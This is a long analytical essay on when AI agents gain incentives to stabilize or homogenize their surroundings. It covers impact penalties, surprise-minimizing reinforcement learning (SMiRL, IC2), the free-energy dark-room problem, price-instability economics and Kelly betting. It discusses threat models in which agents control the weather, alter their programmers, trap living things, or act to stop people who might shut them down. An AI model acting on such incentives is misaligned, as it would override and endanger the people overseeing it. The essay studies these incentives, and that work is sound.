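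Many designs modelled on living things set a range rather than an exact target. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes artificial agents with internal variables such as energy and heat, each with a preferred range and a penalty for leaving it. A range weakens the incentive to reduce variety. If the crop tolerated 9 to 11 hours of light and only the distance outside that range counted as an error, a greenhouse system that could not respond would gain 1 from stabilizing instead of 4. If the crop tolerated 8 to 12 hours, the gain would be zero.

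Having to keep many variables within range can restore the incentive, particularly if leaving any range is fatal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives work as limits to satisfy because the body's variables have lethal bounds. If an agent has 100 such variables, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving its range on a given day, at least one will leave its range on 63 per cent of days. That agent has much more to gain from a calmer environment than an agent with one such variable. But if all the variables are inside its body, a good shell may protect them without changing the environment.

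An agent that tries to preserve the whole world counts every change as an error, including the weather and whatever people decide to do, and its own corrections cause further changes. Because nothing lies outside the world, the agent cannot move variety elsewhere or shield what it protects from outside changes, so it has to act on the sources of change.

Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent removes the direct reason to stop other people's actions, but at this scale it may bring back an indirect one. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines an AI told to cure cancer while moving matter as little as possible from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Weather is chaotic, so almost any action will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere. The AI might therefore take control of the weather so that its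 later actions would disturb nothing further. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course, or alter its programmers to behave as they would have without it. Arbital calls the incentives for such actions stasis incentives.

An agent that held the world to the course events would have taken without it would keep the forests, cities and arguments that course includes, so the world would not necessarily become uniform. It would become more predictable to the agent, because people could no longer depart from that course. Controlling the weather is a clearer case of reducing variety, because it removes the chaos itself.

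Chaos can also have the opposite effect. Arbital notes that if every action already disturbs the atmosphere as much as possible, the agent may as well move the air wherever it likes. The penalty then has no influence, just as unreachability had none in the sushi gridworld. Lindner and colleagues expect that a strong penalty in a chaotic environment would often make an agent do nothing. Whether a whole-world goal leads to control, inaction or indifference therefore depends on how the penalty measures change and how heavily it is weighted. The arguments for each outcome rest on thought experiments and general reasoning, and the gridworld results cannot show which would occur.

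People are the hardest part of the world to classify. In *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Turner calls an agent clingy if it stops others from having effects as well as limiting its own. Penalizing an agent for everything that happens makes it clingy, because other people's actions count against it. Exempting what people do removes that motive, but lets the agent escape the penalty by manipulating people into acting for it. A commenter on the essay questions whether penalizing people's reactions to the agent would lead it to immobilize them, since immobilizing people is itself a very large effect. Such a penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid influencing them. Turner answers that it is unclear how to count stopping people from having effects as an effect without also giving the agent a strong incentive to offset what it has done.

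## Agents trained to minimize surprise

Rewarding an agent for experiencing little surprise can give it an incentive to keep its surroundings steady, even if nobody gives it a target or a state to preserve. Surprise is low when the agent encounters states to which its own model assigned a high probability. Researchers have trained several such agents in simulation, and the results show when this reward leads an agent to control its surroundings or to hide from them.

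### A reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned this idea into a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The agent starts each run with an almost empty record of the states it has visited and fits a probability model to that record. At every step it observes the current state and receives the reward

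log p(current state),

where p is the probability the model gave to that state beforehand. The agent then adds the state to its record and refits the model. When it chooses its next action, it takes into account the current state, the model and the time elapsed, so it can plan for how its own expectations will change.

The agent's reward is its surprise with the sign reversed. Since average surprise is never lower than the entropy of the states visited, an agent that keeps its average surprise low also keeps that entropy low.

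Suppose the greenhouse system earns this reward and records the hours of sunlight each day. Six of the first eight days have 8 hours and two have 12. If the model uses these frequencies as probabilities, another 8-hour day has 0.4 bits of surprise and another 12-hour day has 2 bits. If the system's mirrors and shades can hold the sunlight at any level, it has a reason to make every day an 8-hour day. After eight more such days, the surprise of the next one falls to 0.2 bits. If the run had begun with mostly 12-hour days, the system could have settled on 12 hours instead, because the reward doesn't depend on the crop's need for 10 hours.

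A system trained to minimize surprise has fewer alternatives to stabilizing its environment than one with a fixed target. With a fixed target, lamps and blinds that cost nothing to run removed any gain from steadier sunlight. Here they do so only if the system records the light inside the greenhouse and ignores the sunlight outside. If it records both, perfect correction indoors still leaves two kinds of day, and so about 1 bit of surprise. Forecasting does not help either, because the model tracks only how often each state occurs. The reward therefore favours states that stay the same over time, not merely predictable ones. If the sunlight alternated daily between 8 and 12 hours, a forecaster could predict it perfectly, but this system's surprise would still be about 1 bit a day.

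### Tetris, fireballs and falling robots

In the video game Tetris, falling blocks pile up unless the player arranges them into complete rows, which then disappear. A nearly empty board can stay familiar for a long time, while a filling board keeps producing new patterns. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent that Berseth and colleagues had trained directly to avoid losing. Two other agents, which they trained to seek novelty, built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell as training went on.

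Agents trained with the same reward learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects struck it. Under the control of novelty-seeking agents, the robot jumped off both. Adding the surprise-minimizing reward to an ordinary task reward also sped up learning and reduced falls in a walking task, where falling is unusual and hurts performance.

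Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because disruptions occur in them whatever the agent does. They compared the entropy of the states each agent visited with the entropy produced by random actions. The SMiRL agent's entropy was lower by 43.1 in one of the Doom scenarios and by 11.9 in Tetris. But in the Atari game River Raid it was 5.8 higher, and in Berzerk it was only 2.9 lower, while a novelty seeker raised it by 17.2 there. The researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts. The successes therefore show that agents can learn elaborate ways to stabilize an unstable environment when stability is their only reward, but they give no evidence that other goals would lead to the same behaviour.

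A surprise minimizer may accept more surprise at first to reduce it later. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies pursue the agent, and a safe room lies beyond doors whose positions change from run to run. The agent learned to search for the doors, although this meant more surprise early on, but it discovered the safe room only when given an added bonus for exploring. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) found a related weakness. Mice entering an area that may hold a predator tend to wait at the entrance and gather information, but adding a SMiRL reward to an artificial agent did not produce this behavior. The study attributes this to the reward penalizing surprise at every step, whatever its source.

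### Hiding from change or stopping it

SMiRL assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. An agent with a limited view can avoid surprise more easily by looking away. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies how to remove that option. It describes an agent outdoors with a goat that wanders in and out of view. If the agent wants only unsurprising observations, it can go where little moves. If it wants to be certain about the present state of the world, it has to find the goat and watch it. If it wants its beliefs about the world to stay the same over time, it has a reason to find the goat and build a fence around it.

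The IC2 method gives the agent a learned model of the world, including the parts it can't see. The model produces a belief, a probability distribution over possible states. When a moving object leaves the agent's view, the belief about the object's position spreads out. IC2 rewards the agent for beliefs that resemble the average of its beliefs so far in the run. It also gives a bonus for broad current beliefs, to encourage exploration.

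The researchers tested this in TwoRoom, a five-by-five grid with an empty room on one side and two moving particles on the other. The agent sees only the squares around it. It can tag a particle it sees, which stops it permanently. Each run lasts 100 steps, and the averages in the table come from 150 runs per method.

| What the agent seeks | Particles stopped | Particles in view |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs like its earlier ones, plus the bonus (IC2) | 95% | 66% |
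| Beliefs like its earlier ones, without the bonus | 50% | 46% |
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | 25% | 27% |
| Certainty about the present state | 6% | 1% |
| Information about the present state | 0% | 55% |
| Nothing (random actions) | 61% | 28% |
| To stop particles, with full knowledge of their positions | 98% | 91% |

The IC2 agent found the particles and stopped them. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room, and the agent seeking information watched the particles without interfering, since a stopped particle provides no new information. In such a small space, an agent that tags at random stops most of the particles by accident, so the SMiRL agent's figure of 25 per cent reflects avoidance rather than a lack of opportunity. Without its bonus for broad beliefs, even the IC2 reward led to fewer stopped particles than random actions did. In theory, the agent seeking certainty should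 have gone to look at the particles, but it almost never had one in view.

In a larger version with five particles on a 15-by-15 grid, IC2 stopped 58 per cent of the particles, random actions 27 per cent and SMiRL 11 per cent. The information seeker, which had stopped none in the small room, stopped 26 per cent.

IC2 works only on disturbances that the agent's model represents. An agent that does not know the particles exist has no reason to stop them, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate policy to explore and collect data for the model. A better model gives an IC2 agent more to stop, because it represents more moving things whose positions the agent is uncertain about. For an agent with a fixed target, by contrast, greater capability could reduce the gain from a steadier environment.

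The things that a surprise-minimizing agent tries to control may include living creatures. In a Doom arena where monsters approach from all sides, the IC2 agent shot an average of 28.2 monsters per run without any reward for shooting, compared with 14.2 for random actions and 0.2 for the information seeker. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that robots with such goals would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that a robot deployed without safeguards might trap or destroy living things. They make an exception for an agent that estimates it could avoid more uncertainty by cooperating. Their warning is an extrapolation from simple games, but it follows directly from the reward, under which an independent creature is a source of changing beliefs.

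### Butterflies and mazes

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared the SMiRL reward with its exact opposite, which rewards an agent for visiting states that were unlikely under its model. They built two simple environments. In one, butterflies move at random across a map and vanish when the agent catches them. In the other, only the agent moves, and it can walk through a maze to an exit.

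The surprise minimizer caught butterflies because each catch reduced the number of possible arrangements of the map. It stood still in the maze. The surprise maximizer found the exit of the maze but avoided the butterflies, which left them free to form new arrangements. Neither agent earned a reward for catching butterflies or reaching the exit.

The researchers then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards. After each run it calculates

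|entropy of its own run − entropy under random actions| ÷ entropy under random actions,

and it comes to favour whichever reward makes this number larger. Suppose random actions produce an entropy of 10 bits, minimizing surprise brings it down to 7, and maximizing surprise raises it to 11. The changes are 30 and 10 per cent, so the agent settles on minimizing.

This adaptive agent learned to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in Tetris. With butterflies, its choice depended on how crowded the map was. On a large map with very few butterflies, random actions caught hardly any, so catching them made the greater difference, and the agent caught almost all of them. With very many butterflies, random actions already caught a large number, so avoiding them made the greater difference, and the agent left them alone. At intermediate densities, it switched back and forth. An agent that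 seeks the greatest influence over its world's entropy therefore has no built-in preference for order, just as an instrumental control incentive does not determine the direction in which an agent will influence a variable.

In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained to maximize the game's score ended up with about the same entropy as agents acting at random, so scoring well depended little on raising or lowering entropy. In the Atari game Freeway, the surprise minimizer scored no points, while the adaptive agent scored slightly more than the surprise maximizer.

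A later paper, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), repeated the butterfly and maze tests on ten-by-ten maps. SMiRL caught 2.71 butterflies per run, only slightly more than the 2.29 caught by random actions, and at its best it reached the maze exit in 1 per cent of runs. Random network distillation, a novelty-seeking method, caught 3.26 butterflies per run and at its best reached the exit every time. Training was much shorter than in the earlier study, with 250,000 steps on the butterfly map instead of 10 million, so SMiRL might have caught up with more training. Still, the result shows that an agent can remove a source of surprise without being trained to minimize surprise.

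Furutanpey and Dustdar's own method, PRIME, is a clearer example of the same point. It rewards an agent for surprise that it can reduce by learning and penalizes it for randomness that learning cannot remove. The PRIME agent caught 3.47 butterflies per run, and the researchers found that it pursued them mainly to seek novelty. Its record of experience included the number of butterflies left, so each catch, by emptying the map further, put the agent in a less familiar situation. In the maze, its success rate peaked at 79 per cent but fell to 4 per cent by the end of training, because little novelty remained once it had explored the maze.

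### Seeking surprise is not the same as learning

A reward for surprise can lead an agent to preserve variety, as it did with the butterflies, but it can also lead an agent to prefer noise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with an imaginary machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In Inspection, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display stays off. In Play, the display stays on and shows random colours that follow a rule the agent already knows.

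If the alarm has even odds of ever ringing, the first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the display adds 1 bit every other step in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. Viteri and colleagues show that an agent rewarded for surprise always chooses play, whatever its discount rate. It learns nothing from the display and gives up the one answer it could not work out for itself. An agent that wants to keep its influence over what it observes makes the same choice, because its actions change what the display shows.

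In the greenhouse, a surprise maximizer could use the mirrors and shades to set the amount of sunlight at random each day. This would add variety, but not a kind that growers would want. An agent seeking information about how plants respond to light might also vary the sunlight, but it could stop once it had learned enough.

### The dark room

The agent that stood still in the maze illustrates an old objection to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. The principle holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Critics argue that an organism with this aim should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Real animals forage, play and explore, so low surprise can't be all they seek.

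Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher, that surprise depends on a model and that an organism's model already contains expectations about how it will live. A creature that expects food and activity would find a long stay in an empty room very surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of the states an agent visits from their average surprise under a particular model. For example, natural selection may have built an aversion to dehydration into the model, so that thirst remains surprising however long it lasts.

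The greenhouse example shows how much the incentive to reduce variety depends on these expectations. Suppose experience never changes the system's model of the sunlight, and its only aim is low average surprise under that model. The weather again brings 8 or 12 hours of sunlight with equal probability, and the mirrors and shades can hold it at 10. In each row of the table, the model spreads the remaining probability over other amounts of sunlight.

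| Probabilities given to 8, 10 and 12 hours | Surprise at 8, 10 and 12 hours | Average surprise when sunlight varies | Gain from stabilizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 (expects moderate days) | 3, 1, 3 bits | 3 | 2 |
| 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 (expects bright days) | 3, 2, 1 bits | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 (expects changeable days) | 2, 3, 2 bits | 2 | −1 |

All three systems minimize surprise, but one would use resources to steady the sunlight, one is indifferent, and one would use resources to keep it varying. Their fixed expectations determine these preferences, as utilities did in the earlier examples. Almost any utility function can be rewritten in this form, so the instruction to minimize surprise rules out very little until someone specifies the model.

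Berseth and colleagues effectively made the same substitution in an experiment with Tetris. Before the game began, they filled the agent's record with boards they had chosen, showing a box or a checkerboard. The agent then arranged the falling blocks to resemble the pattern. The reward formula had not changed, but the agent was now pursuing a target the researchers had given it.

The reply also requires expectations that persist despite contrary evidence. If the greenhouse system expects 10 hours of sunlight and sees 8 every day for months, a good forecaster would revise the expectation. But to stay motivated to bring about 10 hours, the system must go on expecting them. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues that this is the difference between beliefs and desires. Beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world changes to fit them, and a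 theory with only a single set of predictions cannot make this distinction. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, which works within Friston's framework, reaches a compatible result. Minimizing free energy leads an agent to a model that fits its environment and, if the agent has built-in preferences, also to outcomes it prefers.

*Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* responds to the dark-room objection by pointing out that models differ between species and individuals, so what an organism minimizes has to be studied case by case. This is a fair defence, but it means that the principle alone cannot predict whether an organism will make its surroundings less varied. *The Problems with Prediction* adds that a theory broad enough to answer the objection easily may have little empirical content.

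The reply therefore makes surprise minimization close to ordinary goal pursuit, but the two still differ in how they treat information. In Friston's framework, as Furutanpey and Dustdar describe it, an agent values information about the state of the world and how the world works, in addition to preferred outcomes. An ordinary maximizer of expected utility values information only when it might lead to a better choice. Valuing information in itself gives an agent a reason to switch on the light in a dark room, so it has a weaker incentive to simplify the world than an agent with the same preferences and no interest in information.

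The standard reply to the dark-room problem does not work for SMiRL, because a SMiRL agent's expectations come from its own recent history. An agent that has spent long enough in a dark room expects darkness. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) proposes changing the environment instead of the model, by limiting resources such as energy so that otherwise stable habits become unsustainable. A hungry agent would then have to leave the room. But if it could secure a constant supply of food, the reward for minimizing surprise would give it a reason to do so and then return.

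## Open-ended maximizing

An agent that wants as many tomatoes as possible has no target level to maintain and no attachment to familiar states. How much the agent gains, if at all, from stabilizing its surroundings depends on V's curvature, but preferring more tomatoes to fewer determines only the direction of V's slope. So even though disruptions can threaten the harvest, the agent won't necessarily benefit from stabilizing its surroundings.

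The table describes four agents for which more is always better. In each row, d is 8 or 12 with equal probability, and stabilizing fixes it at 10. In the first and last rows, d is the hours of sunlight. In the middle two rows, it is the price of tomatoes, which the agent cannot influence.

| What the agent values | Average when d varies | Value when d is 10 | Gain from stabilizing |
|---|---|---|---|
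| A yield of ten tomatoes per hour of sunlight | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Profit, choosing output after seeing the price | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| Profit, choosing output before seeing the price | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The natural logarithm of the hours of sunlight | 2.28 | 2.30 | 0.02 |

The producer in the middle rows earns d × q − ½q² from an output of q, where d is the price. This is the plant-feed problem with price in place of sunlight, so the producer's best output equals the price it expects. If it sees the price first, it makes either 8 units for a profit of 32 or 12 units for a profit of 72. If it has to commit in advance, it makes 10 units.

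The logarithmic agent's gain of 0.02 is in its own units, and means that the agent would accept a steady 9.8 hours of sunlight in place of the varying supply, a sacrifice of about 2 per cent. Now suppose that two agents run the same flexible producer, and that one values profit linearly and the other values its logarithm. To the logarithmic agent, an even chance of a profit of 32 or 72 is worth the same as a certain 48, so it would pay up to 2 units a day to have the price fixed at 10. The linear agent also wants unlimited profit, but it would pay up to 2 units a day to keep the price varying.

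Bloom (2014), in *Time-varying uncertainty in macro*, a set of lecture slides, sums up the general point: "Uncertainty needs curvature to matter".

### Unstable prices

The table's second row is an instance of Oi's 1961 result that variation in price raises a competitive firm's average profit. *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) explains that this happens because profit rises at an increasing rate as the price goes up. In its example, a rise in price from 8 to 10 adds 18 to profit, and a further rise to 12 adds 22, because by then the firm is selling more units. Friberg and Martensen, in *Variability and average profits*, show that variation in input prices raises average profits for the same reason, and they extend the result to firms with some power over their own prices.

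A firm may even have reason to create variation. *When Should Firms Expose Themselves to Risk?* considers a firm that can set its price after seeing how well an advertising campaign worked. Such a firm often does better with a campaign whose results are less certain, even if the expected result is the same.

Waugh's matching result for consumers, in *Does the Consumer Benefit from Price Instability?* (1944), depends on the level at which the price settles. In the earlier tomato example, growers sell 8 tonnes at a price of 12 in a bad year and 12 tonnes at a price of 8 in a good one. If the price stayed at 10 instead, buyers who took the same amount each year would spend the same over two years as they would if it alternated between 8 and 12. With the alternating prices, they could do better by buying more in the cheap year. A steady price of 10 is therefore no better for them.

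If the price stayed at 9.6, buyers could still take 8 tonnes one year and 12 the next for a total of 192, the same as they paid before, or they could choose quantities that suited them better. A steady 9.6 is therefore no worse for them. Waugh (1966) states in *Consumer Aspects of Price Instability* the general rule that consumers lose if prices settle at or above the simple average of the varying prices, and gain if prices settle at or below the weighted average, which is 9.6 in this market.

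The price at which a public store could sell the average harvest was also 9.6, not 10. In *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability*, Samuelson (1972) objected to Waugh mainly on grounds of feasibility. Newbery and Stiglitz quote his conclusion that "no bootstrap operation of manufactured price instability" could make both producers and consumers better off where competition would have produced stable prices. They accept the argument for ideal markets but list exceptions, including markets with distorting taxes, imperfect competition or missing insurance.

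Samuelson's objection concerns prices, which respond to what everyone buys and sells. It is weaker against an agent facing a natural disturbance. For example, a greenhouse that uses bright days well does not reduce the average amount of sunlight. However, an AI system large enough to move the markets it trades in could not treat their prices as independent of its own trades.

### Forecasts, machinery and delay

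Oi's result also depends on when the firm learns the price. *Uncertainty, Instability, and the Competitive Firm* (Shalit, Schmitz and Zilberman, 1982) distinguishes unstable prices, which a firm may know before it acts, from uncertain prices, which it does not. Oi's firms face unstable prices and know the price when they choose their output. A firm that has to choose in advance and cares only about expected profit acts as though the price were fixed at its average.

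Better forecasts move an agent gradually from one case to the other. Suppose the producer has a forecast that is right three times in four. After a high forecast it expects a price of 11 and makes 11 units, and after a low forecast it expects 9 and makes 9. Its average profit is 50.5, and fixing the price at 10 would lower that by 0.5. With a perfect forecast, fixing the price would lower its average profit by 2. An open-ended maximizer of this kind therefore has less reason to steady the world as it gets better at predicting it.

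Shalit and colleagues note in a footnote that firms in a stable environment may build different plants from firms in an unstable one, which a comparison that holds costs fixed leaves out. Suppose a specialized plant could make exactly 10 units a day for 47 instead of 50. With the price fixed at 10, its owner would earn 53, more than the 52 that the flexible producer earns from varying prices, so even a linear maximizer would prefer a steady price. Specialization would need to cut costs by more than 2 a day to have this effect.

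Changing output can also be expensive. The price in the example changes on half of all days, so if each switch between 8 and 12 units costs more than 4, following the price earns less than making 10 units every day. But the producer can still make 10 units a day and earn an average of 50, so adjustment costs can remove its reason to like variation but don't give it a reason to reduce it.

Bloom reports in his slides that firms often postpone investment and hiring when uncertainty rises, especially if they cannot easily reverse those decisions. This does not show that firms would pay for a steadier world. A firm may delay because it expects to learn which project to choose, and the option to wait is more valuable when the projects could turn out very differently. Bloom also describes the evidence for a negative effect of uncertainty as suggestive but not definitive, and one of the studies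 he cites found that uncertainty reduced investment and hiring but increased research and development.

### Choosing after seeing the alternatives

An agent gains the same advantage when it can try several things and keep the best. Suppose the greenhouse system tests ten strains of tomato whose yields follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 kilograms per bed and a standard deviation of 10 kilograms. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strain should yield about 115 kilograms. If the standard deviation were 20 kilograms, the best strain should yield about 131. If all ten strains were identical, each would yield 100 kilograms and the system would gain nothing by testing them.

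This is an incentive to preserve differences between things. Homogenization in the strict sense would remove the advantage of choosing the best strain, and partial similarity would reduce it. If every pair of strains had a correlation of 0.75, the best strain's expected advantage would fall by half, from 15.4 kilograms to 7.7. Variety also has diminishing returns. Testing a hundred independent strains instead of ten would raise the expected best result only from about 115 kilograms to 125, so the incentive to preserve variety is limited.

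An agent that picks winners needs to recognize them. Rasmusen (2020), in *Why Firms Reduce Business Risk Revisited*, distinguishes uncertainty about how good a project is from noise in its year-to-year results. In Rasmusen's example, a firm is choosing a soap to sell for three years, and there is a 50% chance that it is well suited to the business.

- A safe soap earns exactly 0 each year.
- A second soap earns 1 a year if the firm is well suited and loses 1 a year if it is not. A bad first year tells the firm to stop, so its expected profit is half of 3 plus half of −1, which is 1.
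- A third soap has the same average returns as the second in each case, but good and bad market years obscure them. An ill-suited firm may sell it for years before it finds out, and the expected profit falls to about 0.4.

The firm cares only about expected profit, yet it would pay to avoid the noise in the third soap's results. But it would not remove the uncertainty about its own suitability by settling for the safe soap. Rasmusen also simulates a firm that unknowingly runs an unprofitable project. In one run, tripling the noise raised the firm's losses before it gave up from 11 to 42.

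In the greenhouse, if the errors in measuring each strain's yield were as large as the true differences between strains, the system's expected advantage from choosing the best would fall from 15.4 kilograms to about 10.9. The system would then have a reason to run its trials under controlled light and temperature while keeping the strains as different as possible. After the trials, though, it might plant the winner in every bed. An agent that needs variety to find the best option can greatly reduce that variety once it has chosen, unless it expects to choose again under new conditions.

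### Growth and entropy

In some problems an agent must commit early, and a wrong guess causes a large loss. Suppose the system has two strains of tomato, one for dull years and one for bright years. Seed of the right strain doubles, and seed of the wrong strain dies. The system must sow before it knows which kind of year is coming, and it sows everything it has.

This is equivalent to repeated betting at fixed two-for-one odds, where a winning stake of 1 returns 2. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast a gambler's capital can grow in such a game. Let q be the probability of the likelier outcome, and suppose the gambler always stakes a fraction ℓ of the current capital on it. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + ℓ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − ℓ. In the long run, the average number of doublings per bet is

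G = q log₂(1 + ℓ) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − ℓ).

The best fraction is ℓ = 2q − 1. Substituting it gives

G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) = 1 − H,

where H is the entropy of a single bet.

With a fair coin, H is 1 bit and the capital does not grow. With a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, H is about 0.47 bits and the capital grows by about 0.53 bits per bet. In the greenhouse, a system facing equally likely dull and bright years should sow the two strains in equal amounts. Half its seed doubles and the other half dies, so its stock stays the same. If nine years in ten are bright, the bright strain should make up 90 per cent of what it sows, and its stock grows by about 44 per cent a year in the long run. If every year is bright, the stock doubles every year. Each bit of entropy that the system removes from the weather adds one bit to its growth rate.

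*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) applies the same formula to living populations. The best possible growth rate equals the rate with perfect information minus the entropy of the environment. The growth lost to uncertainty exactly equals the entropy because an organism survives only if it suits the conditions. If the wrong strain merely grew more slowly, mistakes would do less damage, and the entropy would be an upper limit on the loss.

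The entropy in this formula is the uncertainty that remains when the agent makes its choice, so the agent can reduce it without changing the world. Kelly's paper begins with a gambler who gets the results of baseball games between equally matched teams over a private wire before anyone else. The results vary as much as before, but the gambler's capital doubles with every bet. A perfect weather forecast would help the greenhouse system in the same way. Rivoire and Leibler connect this to the law of requisite variety, since a forecast is worth at most the number of bits it reveals about the environment. The system should buy the forecast or steady the weather, whichever costs less.

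Steadier weather would also make what the system grows more uniform, as a more predictable world does for this kind of agent's holdings in general. The system keeps both strains as a hedge as long as it cannot predict the year's weather. Rivoire and Leibler note that with perfect information, every member of a population can take the form that suits the coming conditions, and the population becomes homogeneous.

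### When the odds adjust

Kelly's gain from lower entropy disappears if payoffs adjust to the change. Suppose the system bets on the weather against other people instead of growing seed. Once nine years in ten are bright, nobody will keep offering two for one on a bright year. Kelly explains that generous odds attract more bets, which drive the odds towards fair ones. Fair odds would return 1.11 per unit staked on a bright year and 10 per unit staked on a dull one.

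*Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) expresses the growth rate as a payoff term minus the entropy minus a penalty for betting on wrong probabilities. The table shows the payoff term and the entropy for an agent that bets on the right probabilities, so the penalty is zero. The last column shows the growth rate of an agent that knows each result in advance.

| Weather and odds | Payoff term | Entropy | Growth without a forecast | Growth with a perfect forecast |
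|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances, two-for-one odds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% bright, two-for-one odds | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 90% bright, fair odds | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

When the odds adjust, the fall in the payoff term exactly cancels the benefit of lower entropy. Stiffelman concludes that an investor can profit only by disagreeing with the market and being closer to the truth. In the last column, an agent with a perfect forecast and fair odds grows by 1 bit a year in unpredictable weather, where the chances are even and two-for-one odds are therefore fair, but by only 0.47 bits in predictable weather. Each bit of entropy removed from the weather reduces this agent's growth by one bit, because its advantage comes from knowing what others do not.

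A growing agent's incentive therefore depends on where its growth comes from. An agent that gathers its own energy and materials faces nearly fixed odds, just as a farmer's seed multiplies at the same rate whether or not other growers can foresee the weather. If the agent grows by trading or speculating, its payoffs change with what other people do.

### Ruin

On the 90 per cent coin, a gambler maximizes expected capital by staking everything on every bet, not by following Kelly's plan. After ten bets, the gambler's expected capital is about 357 times the original stake, compared with 141 times under Kelly's plan. But the gambler has a 65 per cent chance of having lost everything, and would go broke with probability one if the betting continued indefinitely. An agent whose utility is linear in capital at the end of the ten bets would still stake everything, because it has no special aversion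 to ruin.

Stiffelman argues that maximizing logarithmic growth is objectively the best way to invest, against Samuelson's view that the logarithm is an arbitrary choice of utility. Kelly claimed only that in an endless game, a gambler who maximizes the growth rate G will eventually get ahead of one who always stakes any other fixed fraction, and will stay ahead. He conceded that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right choice would depend on how much the gambler minded being broke. A gambler who could stake only one dollar a week, without reinvesting, should maximize expected winnings. The theorem about endless play therefore does not show that every open-ended maximizer will act as if its utility were logarithmic.

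A linear maximizer avoids a risk of ruin when the expected loss of future output exceeds the gain from taking the risk. Suppose the greenhouse yields an average of 100 tomatoes a day, and each day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a frost that destroys it permanently. On average, it will last about 1,000 days and produce 100,000 tomatoes. Halving the chance of frost would double both figures. The system would therefore give up as much as half its daily yield for that protection, but it would give up nothing to end the ordinary variation between 8 and 12 hours of sunlight.

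Frost makes the value function curve at the cold end of the temperature range, because a very cold night prevents all later harvests and an unusually warm one brings no comparable benefit. A heater that switches on only in severe frost removes the threat and leaves every other kind of weather as it was. If the threat comes from people who might shut the greenhouse down, the system similarly has a motive to stop them, but not to make their lives more uniform in other respects.

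Ordinary variation becomes a threat when an agent has few reserves. Suppose the system's stock of seed rises by one sack on 60 per cent of days and falls by one on the rest, and the system cannot continue if the stock reaches zero. If it starts with s sacks, its chance of eventually running out is (2/3)ˢ.

| Sacks in reserve | Chance of eventual ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

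If the stock instead grew by a steady fifth of a sack each day, the same average rate, the system would never be ruined. The benefit of that steadiness is large for a system with one sack but almost disappears for a system with twenty. An agent can therefore protect itself by accumulating reserves as well as by calming its environment, and the more reserves it has, the less incentive it has to calm its environment. This assumes that the shocks do not grow along with the agent, since a disaster that could destroy every sack at once would remain a threat however many there were.

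Firms face milder versions of this problem. Rasmusen lists reasons why a firm with no aversion to risk might still avoid it, including how lenders, suppliers and customers behave when they expect a bankruptcy, and that borrowing costs more than using the firm's own earnings. But the prospect of failure can also make variation attractive. Bloom's slides list bankruptcy as one source of beneficial uncertainty, since a firm keeps the gains from a good outcome but can use bankruptcy to escape part of the losses from a bad one. Similarly, if the greenhouse needed at least 11 hours of sunlight tomorrow to survive, fixing the sunlight at 10 hours would guarantee its failure, while letting it vary would give the greenhouse an even chance of surviving.

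### Uniformity through conversion

An open-ended maximizer can reduce variety even if it has no interest in predictability. Suppose the valley holds forty crops in equal numbers of beds, and the system values only tomatoes. The other crops contribute nothing to its goal, so it replaces them all with tomatoes, and the variety of crops falls from about 5.3 bits to zero. The weather still varies as much as before, and the system may even prefer that it does.

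In the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, an AI carries out the same process on the largest scale by turning the universe into paperclips. The AI takes matter because it can use it. A stabilizing agent would leave alone a granite hill that has barely changed for a million years, since the hill poses no problem for it, but the paperclip maximizer would use the hill as raw material. Both may ignore a storm over a distant ocean if it threatens nothing the stabilizing agent protects and contains nothing the maximizer can use.

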